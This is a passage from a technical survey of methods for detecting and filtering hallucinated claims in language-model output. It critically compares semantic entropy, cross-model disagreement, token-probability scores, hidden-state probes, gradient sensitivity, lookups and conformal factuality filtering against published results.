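The variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how unevenly the two models disagree across the possible tokens. It depends on both p_M and p_O, so it cannot be calculated from p_M alone.

Suppose a model gives 1931 a probability of 0.9 and 1934 a probability of 0.1. If the stronger model gives the same probabilities, δ is zero for both years and the variance is zero. If the stronger model reverses the probabilities, δ is 2.20 for 1931 and −2.20 for 1934. The KL divergence is then 1.76 and the variance is 1.74. Repeated answers from the first model would look the same in both cases, with about nine in ten giving 1931.

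This is correct, but a detector can be useful without determining the variance exactly. Support scores have reached AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.8 on claims from several models, even though nobody can calculate whether a claim is true from a model's own probabilities. A detector's usefulness depends on how closely the model's uncertainty tracks its errors in practice.

Chakrabarti's measurements give this point only limited support. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities rose when a fabrication began, then lost half of that rise in less than one token. The standard deviation of δ took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to lose half of its rise, so the model looked confident again before its disagreement with the stronger model had faded, but only for a few tokens. Once both measures had settled, entropy was still 11% to 45% above its level before the fabrication, depending on the model, while the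 standard deviation was at most 9% above.

Each repeated answer starts from the original prompt, not from the earlier fabrication, so the drop in next-token entropy doesn't directly apply to repeated answers. It could still affect methods that show the model the earlier text before asking about a claim.

Chakrabarti also tested whether the risk causes later errors. Where the two models diverged strongly, a program adjusted the smaller model's probabilities to reduce the variance of δ without changing its average. With the best setting for each of six models, the share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. Increasing the variance gave no such improvement in the four models where Chakrabarti could test it properly. This is evidence that the stronger model's probabilities contain useful information, though Chakrabarti chose the best settings after seeing the results and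 had only about 20 starting answers for some models.

A narrower version of the experiment is less convincing. Chakrabarti picked answers with two false claims in a row and adjusted the probabilities only between them, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. But because the second claim was false in every answer picked, any change that made the model write something new would have prevented some of these errors. According to the table, the 8-billion-parameter model's next claim after a false one is true about half the time. A fresh draw might therefore have prevented about 50% of the second errors, while the adjustment prevented only 33% to 39%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a fresh draw might have prevented 40%, and the adjustment prevented 50% to 52%.

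### True claims that look uncertain

Detectors also flag true claims, and answers that differ in precision are a common cause. Farquhar and colleagues print three answers about BSkyB's launch date, two giving 1 October 1998 and one giving only 1998. The full date entails the year but is not entailed by it, so their program put the year-only answer in a separate group. The entropy of these three answers is 0.64, the same as if the third had given a different year. Naive entropy correctly predicted no confabulation here, although it does much worse overall.

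For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues use a looser rule that requires entailment in only one direction. This rule would fix the BSkyB example but could hide real conflicts. Suppose the answers are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998", in that order. The program compares each full date only with "1998". Both dates entail "1998", so all three answers form one group and the entropy is zero, even though the full dates contradict each other. If one of the full dates came first, the other would start a new group, so the result would depend on the order of the answers.

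Precise claims will tend to get lower support scores than vague ones, as will true details that most answers omit. The answer that gives only 1998 supports the claim that the service launched in 1998, but not the claim that it launched on 1 October 1998. With these three answers, the first claim scores 1 and the second 0.67, although both may be true.

Ambiguous questions can produce false alarms even when every answer is precise. Pawar and colleagues give the example of a question about the size of criminal juries, which can have 6, 7, 12 or 15 members depending on the jurisdiction. The test accepts all four numbers. If a model gives all four equally often, its answers have an entropy of 1.39, the same as if it had invented four birthdays. The answers are compatible when each includes its jurisdiction, but a program that compares only the numbers will count them as conflicting.

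Despite these false alarms, semantic entropy did better on AmbigQA than on most of the other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.63 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.71 for GPT-5.1. Wrong answers still varied more than right ones on average. On SQuAD, where the model had to find an answer in a given passage, the AUROC was only 0.45 for GPT-4.1-mini. Correct answers varied slightly more than wrong ones, so flagging the most varied answers would have been a little worse than choosing at random.

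Some flags on true claims are still reasonable. In the Sotorasib example, the model sometimes named the correct mutation and sometimes a different one. Flagging the correct answer counts as a false alarm under the usual scoring, but the user would have good reason to check the claim because the model might have given a different answer. A flag on the BSkyB date gives the user no such reason, since the model's answers were compatible each time.

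### How many errors still vary

Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations make up a large share of errors, so a detector that finds only these is still valuable. As evidence, they note that semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than embedding regression, which learns from graded answers and so could find errors of any kind. This is weak evidence about the mix of errors, because their regression may have been a poor detector. Tan and colleagues trained a small neural network on models' internal states, and it did better than semantic entropy in six of eight comparisons, even on inconsistent errors.

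Tan and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the share of errors that are consistent across repeated answers. The AUROC for all errors is the average of the AUROCs for consistent and inconsistent errors, weighted by how common each is. In their tests, semantic entropy averaged 0.46 on consistent errors and 0.88 on inconsistent ones. Farquhar and colleagues' overall figure of 0.79 would then correspond to about 22% consistent errors. The two groups used different models and questions, so the real share could be quite different, but the estimate fits the view that most errors by 2023 models varied from answer to answer.

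The share of errors that vary between answers is probably falling. Tan and colleagues found that larger models make fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, which repeated answers can't reveal. Suppose a small model makes 36 inconsistent and 4 consistent errors on 100 questions, and a large one makes 8 and 4. The consistent share rises from 10% to 33%. With the averages above, the AUROC of semantic entropy would fall from 0.84 to 0.74, even though the large model makes less than a third as many errors.

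Similarly, Chakrabarti found that both first fabrications and those that followed had lower entropy in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 0.6-billion-parameter one. Althoubi found that wrong answers agree more often when a model reasons before answering.

The evidence from newer models is mixed, however. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Pawar and colleagues measured semantic entropy's AUROC at 0.50 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.58 for GPT-5.1 and 0.62 for GPT-5.4. On AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 scored about the same as GPT-4.1-mini. These results show no clear decline, though each set had only about 200 questions, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Discrete semantic entropy also worked well on the claims that Zhao and colleagues took from DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which suggests that many errors in those models' long answers still varied. Tan and colleagues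 counted errors only on short questions, and a long answer gives a model many more chances to invent a minor detail that it won't repeat.

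## Adding evidence from rewordings, other models and the model's internal states

Sampling more answers to the same prompt can't expose a false claim that the model makes every time. A detector needs other evidence, such as answers to a reworded question, answers from a different model, the model's internal states or an outside source.

### Rewording the question

Sometimes the wording of a question leads a model to the wrong answer. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give the example of 3691, a prime number. When they asked "Is 3691 a prime number?", the model repeatedly answered no and named false factors such as 7 and 13. When they asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, it correctly answered yes.

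In their method, a language model writes ten rewordings of a question and checks that each means the same as the original. The model under test answers each rewording once. A language model then compares each reworded question-answer pair with the original pair, because a "no" to one wording can mean the same as a "yes" to another. The score is the share of reworded pairs that don't match the original.

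The researchers tested this on GPT-3.5 with 250 examples each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, two sets of open questions. Ten answers to the original wording gave an AUROC of 0.742 on HotpotQA and 0.705 on Natural Questions. Rewording raised these to 0.813 and 0.772 with about the same number of answers, plus the calls to write and check the rewordings. The gains levelled off after about five rewordings.

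They also report AUROCs above 0.99 on questions about prime numbers and US senators, but these tests were unrealistic. The researchers wrote the false answers themselves. The correct answer to every prime question was yes, so a rule that flagged every "no" would have scored perfectly on those questions.

Each of these questions had a single answer. For a biography, rewording the whole prompt probably changes little, so rewording a question about one claim makes more sense. Farquhar and colleagues already ask six questions about each claim, though they measure disagreement separately for each question.

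*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) combines one rewording with many other signals. The method uses about 30 answers from Mistral 7B to calculate 31 measures, including semantic entropy, token probabilities and the similarity between answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. All the answers come from Mistral, although the paper's subtitle describes the method as "cross-model". A classifier trained on seven labelled datasets combines the measures into one score. Its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy alone.

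Much of this gain may come from the classifier recognising which dataset a question came from. The share of wrong answers ranged from 27% to 85% between datasets, so knowing the dataset already helps predict whether an answer is wrong. When the researchers trained and tested on each dataset separately, AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.75, averaging 0.63, though having fewer training examples could explain part of the drop. The labels are also unreliable. An answer counted as correct if its embedding was similar enough to that of the reference answer, so an answer with the wrong year could pass.

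The rewording itself seems to have added little. A reduced version with five answers and four measures of disagreement had an AUROC of 0.78, and the full version had 0.79 in the same test.

### Asking a second model

A second model may have learned a fact that the first one gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this by putting the same reworded questions to Guanaco 33B, an open model. Adding its answers raised AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.813 to 0.870 but made no difference on Natural Questions. In a test on the senator questions where every answer was false, rewording alone caught 97% of the answers, but adding Guanaco reduced this to 86% because Guanaco often declined to answer.

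Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use several models of similar size. They calculate two kinds of disagreement from the similarity between answers, which is 1 for answers with the same meaning:

- A model's own disagreement is 1 minus the average similarity among its answers.
- Its disagreement with other models is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and theirs.

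Suppose a model always gives 1931 as a chemist's birth year, and other models give different years, with an average similarity of 0.6 to the first model's answers. The disagreement among the first model's own answers is 0, but its disagreement with the other models is 0.4. The difference indicates how much disagreement the other models add.

The researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. To keep the number of answers equal, they compared ten answers from one model with two from each of the five. Disagreement between models consistently had a higher AUROC than disagreement among one model's answers. The difference between these two levels of disagreement separated wrong answers from right ones best when a model's own answers agreed, which is when repeating the question fails to expose errors. This difference was most informative for tasks with one correct answer,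 such as factual questions.

The method requires no more answers than ordinary sampling, but the user needs access to several models. For a long text, one could have a second model write several biographies and count how many support each claim. The second model's omissions would lower the scores of true claims, just as the first model's do.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A second model helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards:

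| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

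Models may share errors less often on facts in a biography than on multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, some of them deliberately tempting, while a birthday has 364 wrong alternatives. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the measured rates, because two models that are both right then count as sharing an error.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even more similar errors among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This result is weaker evidence about factual claims, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if none of them believed anything false.

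A second model can be useful even if it shares some of the first model's errors. Suppose it is wrong on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It would then confirm 30% of the first model's errors and contradict or decline to confirm the other 70%. But its agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if the two models' errors were independent. A slightly less accurate second model may also catch more errors than the most accurate one if its own errors differ more from the first model's.

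### Token probabilities

Token probabilities can reveal uncertainty that a small sample misses. If a model gives a wrong year a probability of 0.9, ten answers will all contain that year about 35% of the time, and they will then look the same as ten answers containing a year with a probability of 0.999. Token probabilities distinguish the two cases without more sampling. However, they measure the same model's confidence, so like repeated answers, they fail to flag a wrong year that has a probability of 0.999.

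Pawar and colleagues combine two measures of token uncertainty in a score called TopK. The first is the entropy of the most likely candidates for each token, averaged over each answer and then over all the answers. The second is how much the answers differ in their average log-probability. If H_i is the average entropy in answer i and l_i is the average log-probability of its tokens, the score for N answers is

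U = (H_1 + H_2 + … + H_N) / N + Var(l_1, …, l_N).

When all the answers fell into one group, the median TopK score was still higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of seven tasks, though the two sets of scores overlapped heavily.

On GPT-5.4's readings of handwritten cheques, TopK had an AUROC of 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for von Neumann entropy, which uses no token probabilities. On the same model's financial summaries, TopK's AUROC was only 0.56, compared with 0.75 for von Neumann entropy.

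Liew and colleagues also tested token probabilities on questions whose five answers were highly consistent. The entropy calculated from these probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.60 across two Llama models and three datasets, which is better than chance but slightly worse than semantic entropy on the same questions. Token probabilities therefore help detect some consistent errors, but not reliably.

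Combining token probabilities with disagreement between repeated answers worked best overall in Pawar and colleagues' tests. A classifier trained on both ranked first or tied for first in 11 of 26 combinations of model and task, and was within 0.05 AUROC of the best method in 20. The classifier needs labelled examples from the task, and most of the test sets had 200 or fewer. Without labels, the researchers recommend TopK or CoCoA. CoCoA multiplies the uncertainty of an answer's tokens by the answer's average difference in meaning from the repeated answers.

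These scores need no additional answers, but the provider has to return token probabilities. For GPT-5.4, the researchers received only the probability of the chosen token, so the entropy part of TopK was zero and only the differences between answers were left. In a test on finance and law questions, using three candidates for each token instead of one raised TopK's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.72.

### Training a model to state its confidence

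Asking a model how confident it is in each claim ranked claims less well than repeated answers did in Bouchard and colleagues' comparison. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, tried to improve stated confidence through training. In their method, CURE, a model first reasons about a question and then lists its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. Training has four steps:

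1. The model learns the format from examples. An automatic checker compares the claims with retrieved evidence, and another model corrects the confidence values accordingly.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards claims that are relevant, verifiable and consistent with the reasoning.
3. The model learns from pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidence values. The preferred output has lower confidence in false claims and higher confidence in true ones.
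4. Reinforcement learning rewards true claims. It adjusts only the text of the claims, leaving out the confidence values and the reasoning about them.

The corrections supply information that repeated answers lack. A model that is consistently wrong about some kind of fact could learn from them to give claims of that kind low confidence.

The table shows the AUROC for claims by Llama 3.1 8B. Before training, the researchers calculated confidence from token probabilities.

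| Test set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 0.541 | 0.667 |
| LongFact | 0.591 | 0.669 |
| Biographies | 0.691 | 0.676 |

Liu and Wang attribute the original model's good results on biographies to its uniformly low confidence, which suited its many false claims. That could explain good calibration but not a high AUROC, which depends only on the ranking of claims by confidence. The lack of improvement may be specific to this model, since training raised the AUROC of Qwen3-4B on biographies from 0.513 to 0.672.

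Training also changed what the models wrote. The share of true claims in Llama's biographies rose from 46% to 66%, so the AUROCs before and after training come from different sets of claims. None of the baselines used repeated answers, so these results don't show whether CURE ranks claims better than comparing five answers would.

Rewarding accuracy and good confidence values together worked less well. The combined reward added a point for each true claim and subtracted the squared difference between the confidence and the truth. About 95% of the confidence values rose above 0.9. One reason is that most claims were true. If 90% of claims are true, giving every claim a confidence of 0.9 loses only 0.09 points per claim on average, so perfect confidence values could gain no more than that, while making one more claim true gains a whole point.

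Separating the two goals was not enough by itself. Reinforcement learning for confidence alone gave an AUROC of 0.602 on FactBench, compared with 0.648 for the pairs in step 3. Reinforcement learning compares outputs that contain different claims, which hides the effect of the confidence values. The pairs avoid this problem by keeping the claims the same.

CURE requires access to the model's weights and many labelled claims for training. After training, the model gives confidence values with its answer, and the only extra computation is for the reasoning and the list of claims.

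### Probes that predict disagreement

While a model processes text, it represents each token by long lists of numbers called activations or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the list h by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training changes only w and b, so the model itself stays the same.

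In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's hidden states. To get the training targets, they drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1 and calculated the entropy. A trained probe can estimate the entropy from a single pass through the model, without repeated answers, and training it requires no labels for true and false. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the probes are nearly as accurate as ordinary semantic entropy.

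Like semantic entropy, these probes can miss errors that the model repeats consistently. If a model gives the same wrong birthday in all ten training answers, the entropy is zero, just as it is for a birthday the model gets right every time. The probe therefore learns to treat both as certain, and more training examples of this kind won't correct it. The sampling settings can make the problem worse. Kossen and colleagues used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, so whenever one token had a probability of at least 0.9, the decoder dropped all the alternatives. A wrong date with a probability of 0.9 could then look completely certain in the training data.

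### Probes trained on labelled entities

To avoid this blind spot, a probe has to learn from labels that don't depend on the model's confidence. Obeso and colleagues had several open models write long answers, then asked Claude 4 Sonnet to find the names, dates, citations and other entities in them. Claude searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity as supported, unsupported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinated.

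Their probe scores every token, and an entity gets the highest score among its tokens. This suits a phrase like "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong. The researchers also trained a stronger version with adapters, small sets of extra weights in the model's earlier layers.

The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. On the mathematics problems, the detectors judged whole answers rather than entities.

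| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long factual answers | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On LongFact, the probe with adapters caught 72% of the hallucinated entities, compared with 39% for semantic entropy, at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities.

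The probe's advantage over semantic entropy on long answers may come partly from the labels. The probe was trained and tested on the same kind of labels, so it could also have learned the labelling system's mistakes. For example, if web searches often fail to find obscure but real people, a probe that flags obscure names will score well. Semantic entropy isn't trained on the labels, so it couldn't benefit in this way. In a check with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of the errors but also wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. A person who independently labelled 50 entities agreed with the system on 84% of them.

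The mathematics results support a smaller advantage for the probes. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.845 for the linear probe, 0.852 for semantic entropy and 0.885 for the probe with adapters.

Training labels from one kind of answer don't always work well for another. On long answers, probes trained on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers. The gap was less than 0.05 when probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones. Probes transferred better between models, with an AUROC on another model's text typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on their own model's text. A user can therefore check text from a closed service by running it through an open model with a probe, although this takes an extra pass.

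Checking entities also misses some errors. For example, a biography can claim that a real chemist studied at a real university she never attended. The labelling system sometimes marked a longer phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues still consider false relations between real things a limitation. They don't report results for consistent errors separately, so the size of the gain on those errors is unknown.

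Most of the work comes before the probe is in use. The main probes needed about 25,000 labelled answers in total, though 2,000 long answers were enough for good results on three other models. Once trained, a linear probe adds almost no computation to writing an answer. Adapters can change what the model writes, but an extra penalty during training kept the changes very small, and the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.89 on LongFact for the smaller Llama model.

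### Sensitivity to small disturbances

Liew and colleagues looked for a way to tell consistent errors from known facts without training on labels. They propose that a model learns well-supported facts from many different contexts, so small disturbances hardly affect them. An error memorised from a few examples should be easier to disrupt, even if the model repeats it every time.

Their method measures this with gradients, which show how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect the probability of an answer:

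1. The model answers the question, and a separate program picks out the main entity, such as a name.
2. The detector calculates the gradient g for that entity, using only the weights in the model's last block of layers.
3. It adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question and calculates a new gradient, g′.
4. It multiplies the length of the first gradient by a measure of how far the direction changed: S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′)).

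The cosine is 1 if the direction stays the same. A gradient with a length of 2 and a cosine of 0.7 gives a score of 0.6, while one with a length of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.95 gives 0.025. Higher scores indicate likely errors.

On the questions with highly consistent answers, the method had an average AUROC of 0.73 across two Llama models and three datasets, compared with 0.64 for semantic entropy. It came first in all six tests, but its lead varied. For Llama 3 8B, it beat the next-best method by 0.12 on SQuAD and by only 0.005 on Natural Questions.

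The theory doesn't fully explain these results. The proof assumes that the gradient is zero before the noise is added, which would make the score zero for every answer. In practice, the gradient tends to be larger when the model gives the answer a lower probability, so the score may work partly as another measure of token confidence. However, the researchers did find some direct support for the theory. The model's loss curved about 2.5 times as sharply around consistent errors as around facts.

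The amount of noise also matters more than they suggest. For Llama 2 on SQuAD, AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.80 depending on the noise level, although they describe the results as stable to within 2%.

If the theory is right, the method should miss popular misconceptions, because these also appear in many contexts in the training data. The researchers acknowledge that it may flag rare facts that the model learned from only a few examples. They consider this caution desirable in high-stakes uses, but it would make the method less helpful for biographies of little-known people. The method also requires an open model and an entity to examine, and calculating gradients takes more computation than an ordinary pass through the model.

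### Looking claims up

An outside source can contradict a claim that the model always repeats and confirm a true detail that it rarely mentions. Once the support score has settled, usually after about five answers, looking a claim up is therefore better than generating more answers. It is also better when the facts may have changed since the model's training, because every repeated answer could be out of date in the same way. Generating more answers makes sense when no suitable source exists, or when there are only two or three answers so far and the score could still change.

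Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can produce tens of claims, and that looking up each one takes several searches and calls to a language model. Using support scores to choose which claims to look up first can reduce this work.

Suppose a biography has 25 claims, 7 of them false, and a cut-off on the support score selects 70% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones. The user then looks up the selected claims, which number 8.5 on average and include 4.9 false ones. The same number of claims chosen at random would include 2.4 false ones on average.

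Looking up fewer claims can also prevent mistakes, because searches are imperfect. Obeso and colleagues measured that their labelling system found 81% of planted errors and rejected 16% of correct entities. The next table adds these error rates, on the assumption that they apply to claims and don't depend on the support score.

| Claims looked up | Number of lookups | False claims found | True claims wrongly rejected |
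|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Only those with low support | 8.5 | 4.0 | 0.6 |

Checking only the selected claims finds about 70% as many errors as checking every claim, with a third of the lookups, and wrongly rejects far fewer true claims. The real benefit is probably smaller, because obscure true details tend to have low support and are also hard to find online. The selected claims would therefore include more of the true claims that a search wrongly rejects.

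This selection misses any error that the model repeats consistently, because the repeated claim has high support. A user should therefore also look up some well-supported claims, starting with those that would do the most harm if false. If a wrong drug dose would be 20 times as harmful as a wrong award, the user should check a dose with a 10% chance of being false before an award with a 60% chance. These probabilities must come from scores calibrated on labelled claims. Looking up a few well-supported claims at random would also show how many errors the selection misses.

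A model can also decide whether it needs help before it answers. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. They scored the choices by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two options. On mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B scored 0.80 after training, compared with 0.78 for comparing five answers and 0.75 for semantic entropy. The decision took about 151 tokens instead of five full solutions. A similar decision could trigger a search, but the researchers tested whole problems in mathematics and science, not individual claims in a longer text.

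## Using the scores to flag, remove or withhold claims

A program can mark a low-scoring claim for the reader, delete it, or hold back the whole answer. Each option requires a score threshold, and the best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A missed error leaves a false claim in the text without a warning, and a false alarm casts doubt on a true one. Suppose a missed error costs M, a false alarm costs F, and the claim is false with probability p. Leaving the claim alone then costs pM on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p)F. Flagging is cheaper when

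p > F / (F + M).

If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the user should flag every claim that is more likely false than true. If a missed error is nine times as bad, the user should flag every claim with more than a 10% chance of being false.

When a program mistakes a true claim for a confabulation, marking the claim only makes the reader spend time looking it up, but deleting it removes a true statement without the reader ever learning of it. A tool should therefore usually mark more claims than it deletes.

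This rule requires a real probability, which a raw support score is not. The table gives invented results for 100 labelled claims, each checked against five repeated answers.

| Support score | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 16 | 3 | 84% |
| 1 | 32 | 2 | 94% |

If flagging a true claim is as bad as leaving a false one unflagged, the user should flag the claims that score 0 or 0.2. Someone who read the scores as probabilities would also flag those at 0.4, although 60% of them are true. After calibration on these claims, a tool could display 60% instead of 0.4. Without labelled claims, it can still show that two of five repeated answers support the claim, which is correct whether or not the scores are well calibrated.

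Another way to choose a cut-off is to assign a penalty to each mistake and compare the totals. If every mistake has a penalty of 1, flagging the claims at 0 and 0.2 gives a total of 21, from 12 missed errors and 9 false alarms. Flagging only the claims at 0 gives 22, and including those at 0.4 gives 23. If the penalty for a missed error rises to 9 and a false alarm stays at 1, flagging everything below 1 gives the lowest total penalty, missing only 2 errors but raising 40 false alarms. That might be acceptable for marking drug doses, but a program that deleted those claims would remove more than half of the true ones. Bouchard and colleagues chose their cut-offs by F1, which ignores how much each kind of mistake matters to the user, so the cut-offs it favours may be poor choices for a particular use.

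### Deleting claims and rewriting the rest

Jiang and colleagues use the scores to produce a new text with a method they call uncertainty-aware decoding. A program deletes the claims that score below a threshold, and a language model joins the rest into readable prose, which takes one extra call to the model.

Bouchard and colleagues tried this on all five of their models, deleting between 10% and 90% of the claims. When they deleted the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of true claims rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. Per 100 original claims, the filter removed 23 of the 28 false ones but also 27 of the 72 true ones, leaving 45 true and 5 false. Deleting half at random would have removed 14 false and 36 true claims on average.

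The edited biographies were much more reliable but had lost over a third of their correct content. The lost content was probably mostly minor details, which tend to get low scores. Accuracy rose for every model and both sets of prompts. Filtering by entailment generally helped most, graph scores helped almost as much, and question-based scores gave smaller gains.

The figure of 0.90 describes the claims that survived the filter, before any rewriting. The rewriting model can add new mistakes. Given "She trained as a chemist" and "She moved to Paris in 1955", it might write that she moved to Paris to train as a chemist. It might also put back a birth year that the filter had deleted, particularly if the same model invented that year. A similar problem arises in summarization. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method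 that guarantees how often it selects enough of a document's important sentences, but the guarantee no longer applies once a language model has polished the wording. A tool can reduce the risk by splitting the rewritten text into claims again and checking each one against the retained claims.

Deleting a claim also removes the warning that marking it would have given. Bouchard and colleagues point out that the edited text looks more confident, so readers may rely on it too much. In their example, about one claim in ten is still false after editing. Their software therefore returns both the original and edited answers, and lists every claim with its score and whether the filter kept it.

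### Accuracy and the number of claims kept

A stricter threshold gives a more accurate but shorter text. Jiang and colleagues measured this trade-off for GPT-3.5, using five answers about each of 180 people. They varied the threshold and recorded the text's accuracy and number of claims.

The claims came either from the original answer alone or from the merged list of claims in all five answers. Filtering the original answer can only shorten it, but the merged list also offers well-supported claims from the other answers to replace the deleted ones, so the new text can be as long as an ordinary answer and still be more accurate. At equal length, the filtered texts were up to 18% more accurate than GPT-3.5's ordinary answers at temperature 0. They also offered a better trade-off than chain-of-verification, in which the model writes questions to check its own draft and then revises it.

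The merged list worked better for longer texts, but filtering only the original answer reached a higher peak accuracy. This may be because an answer generated at temperature 0 contains fewer chance mistakes than randomly sampled answers.

Closeness centrality, which scores a claim by its position in the graph of claims and answers, produced texts 2% to 4% more accurate than the other scores did. At 95% accuracy, it kept 70% more true claims than the best alternative. It gives different scores to claims with equal support, so the threshold can move in smaller steps. The advantage may not hold for newer models, since Bouchard and colleagues got slightly larger gains from plain entailment than from graph scores.

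### Conformal factuality

A threshold that worked on past answers comes with no assurance about the next one. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the threshold so that a set share of answers, such as 80%, will contain no false claims after filtering. They use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns the scores of almost any model into a guaranteed error rate with the help of a labelled sample. The procedure has four steps:

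1. Collect n answers to prompts like those the system will receive. Split them into claims, score each claim, and label it true or false.
2. For each answer, record the highest score that any false claim received. An answer without false claims gets a value below every possible score.
3. Sort the n recorded values from smallest to largest. With an error target of α, calculate (n + 1)(1 − α), round it up to a whole number k, and use the kth smallest value as the threshold.
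4. In new answers, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

With nine labelled answers and an error target of 20%, k is 10 × 0.8, or 8. If the recorded values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the eighth smallest is 0.7, so the program keeps only claims that score above 0.7.

The proof assumes that the new answer comes from the same source as the nine labelled ones or, more precisely, that the ten answers are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The highest score of a false claim in the new answer is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten values. In eight cases out of ten, it is no higher than the eighth smallest of the labelled values. In those cases, the filter deletes the highest-scoring false claim and all the others. If no values tie, the share of answers without false claims exceeds the target by at most 1/(n +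 1), which puts it between 80% and 90% here.

A claim that scores exactly 0.7 has to be removed, because a false claim in the labelled sample had that score. Such ties are common when support scores come from only a few answers. Mohri and Hashimoto break them with the model's stated confidence and a little random noise.

Stricter error targets require more labelled answers, because the target α can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of labelled answers. A 10% target needs at least 9 answers, a 5% target at least 19, and a 1% target at least 99.

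The proof does not require good scores. Even random scores would meet the target, but the filter would have to delete far more true claims than it would with better scores.

Consistent errors are especially damaging here. If two of the nine labelled answers contain a false claim with a support score of 1, the threshold becomes 1. No claim can score higher than 1, so the filter deletes every claim in every new answer. The guarantee still holds, because an empty answer contains no false claims.

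Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three sets and labelled the claims by hand. They scored each claim by how many of five repeated answers contained it. Only about a quarter of the unfiltered biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. For real Google searches, filtering raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. For competition mathematics, the gain was similar, and filtering removed only about 10% of the claims.

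One of their examples is a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy. The filtered version keeps his profession, newspaper, books and teaching. It leaves out his date and place of birth and a claim that he was nominated three times for the Governor General's Award.

### What the guarantee covers

With a 20% error target, at least 80% of filtered answers contain no false claim, on average over similar prompts and over the labelled samples that could have been used to set the threshold. A threshold set from one small sample can fall short of 80%. With nine labelled answers and no ties, there is about a 20% chance that the threshold will leave fewer than 70% of future answers free of false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The share of test answers with no false claim had a standard deviation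 of about 0.09 across splits, partly because each test used only 25 answers.

The guarantee covers the average over all prompts, so it may not hold for a particular topic. Suppose half the prompts are about famous people and half are about obscure people. If 95% of the answers about famous people are free of false claims, the share for obscure people can be as low as 65% and the average will still be 80%. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Cherian and colleagues extended the method in 2024 to give guarantees that hold across different groups of prompts.

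It doesn't give the probability that a particular claim is true either, so a reader can't conclude that a retained claim has an 80% chance of being true. The chance is often higher, because an answer that fails the test may contain one false claim and nine true ones. But it can be lower for a claim about a subject on which the model is unreliable.

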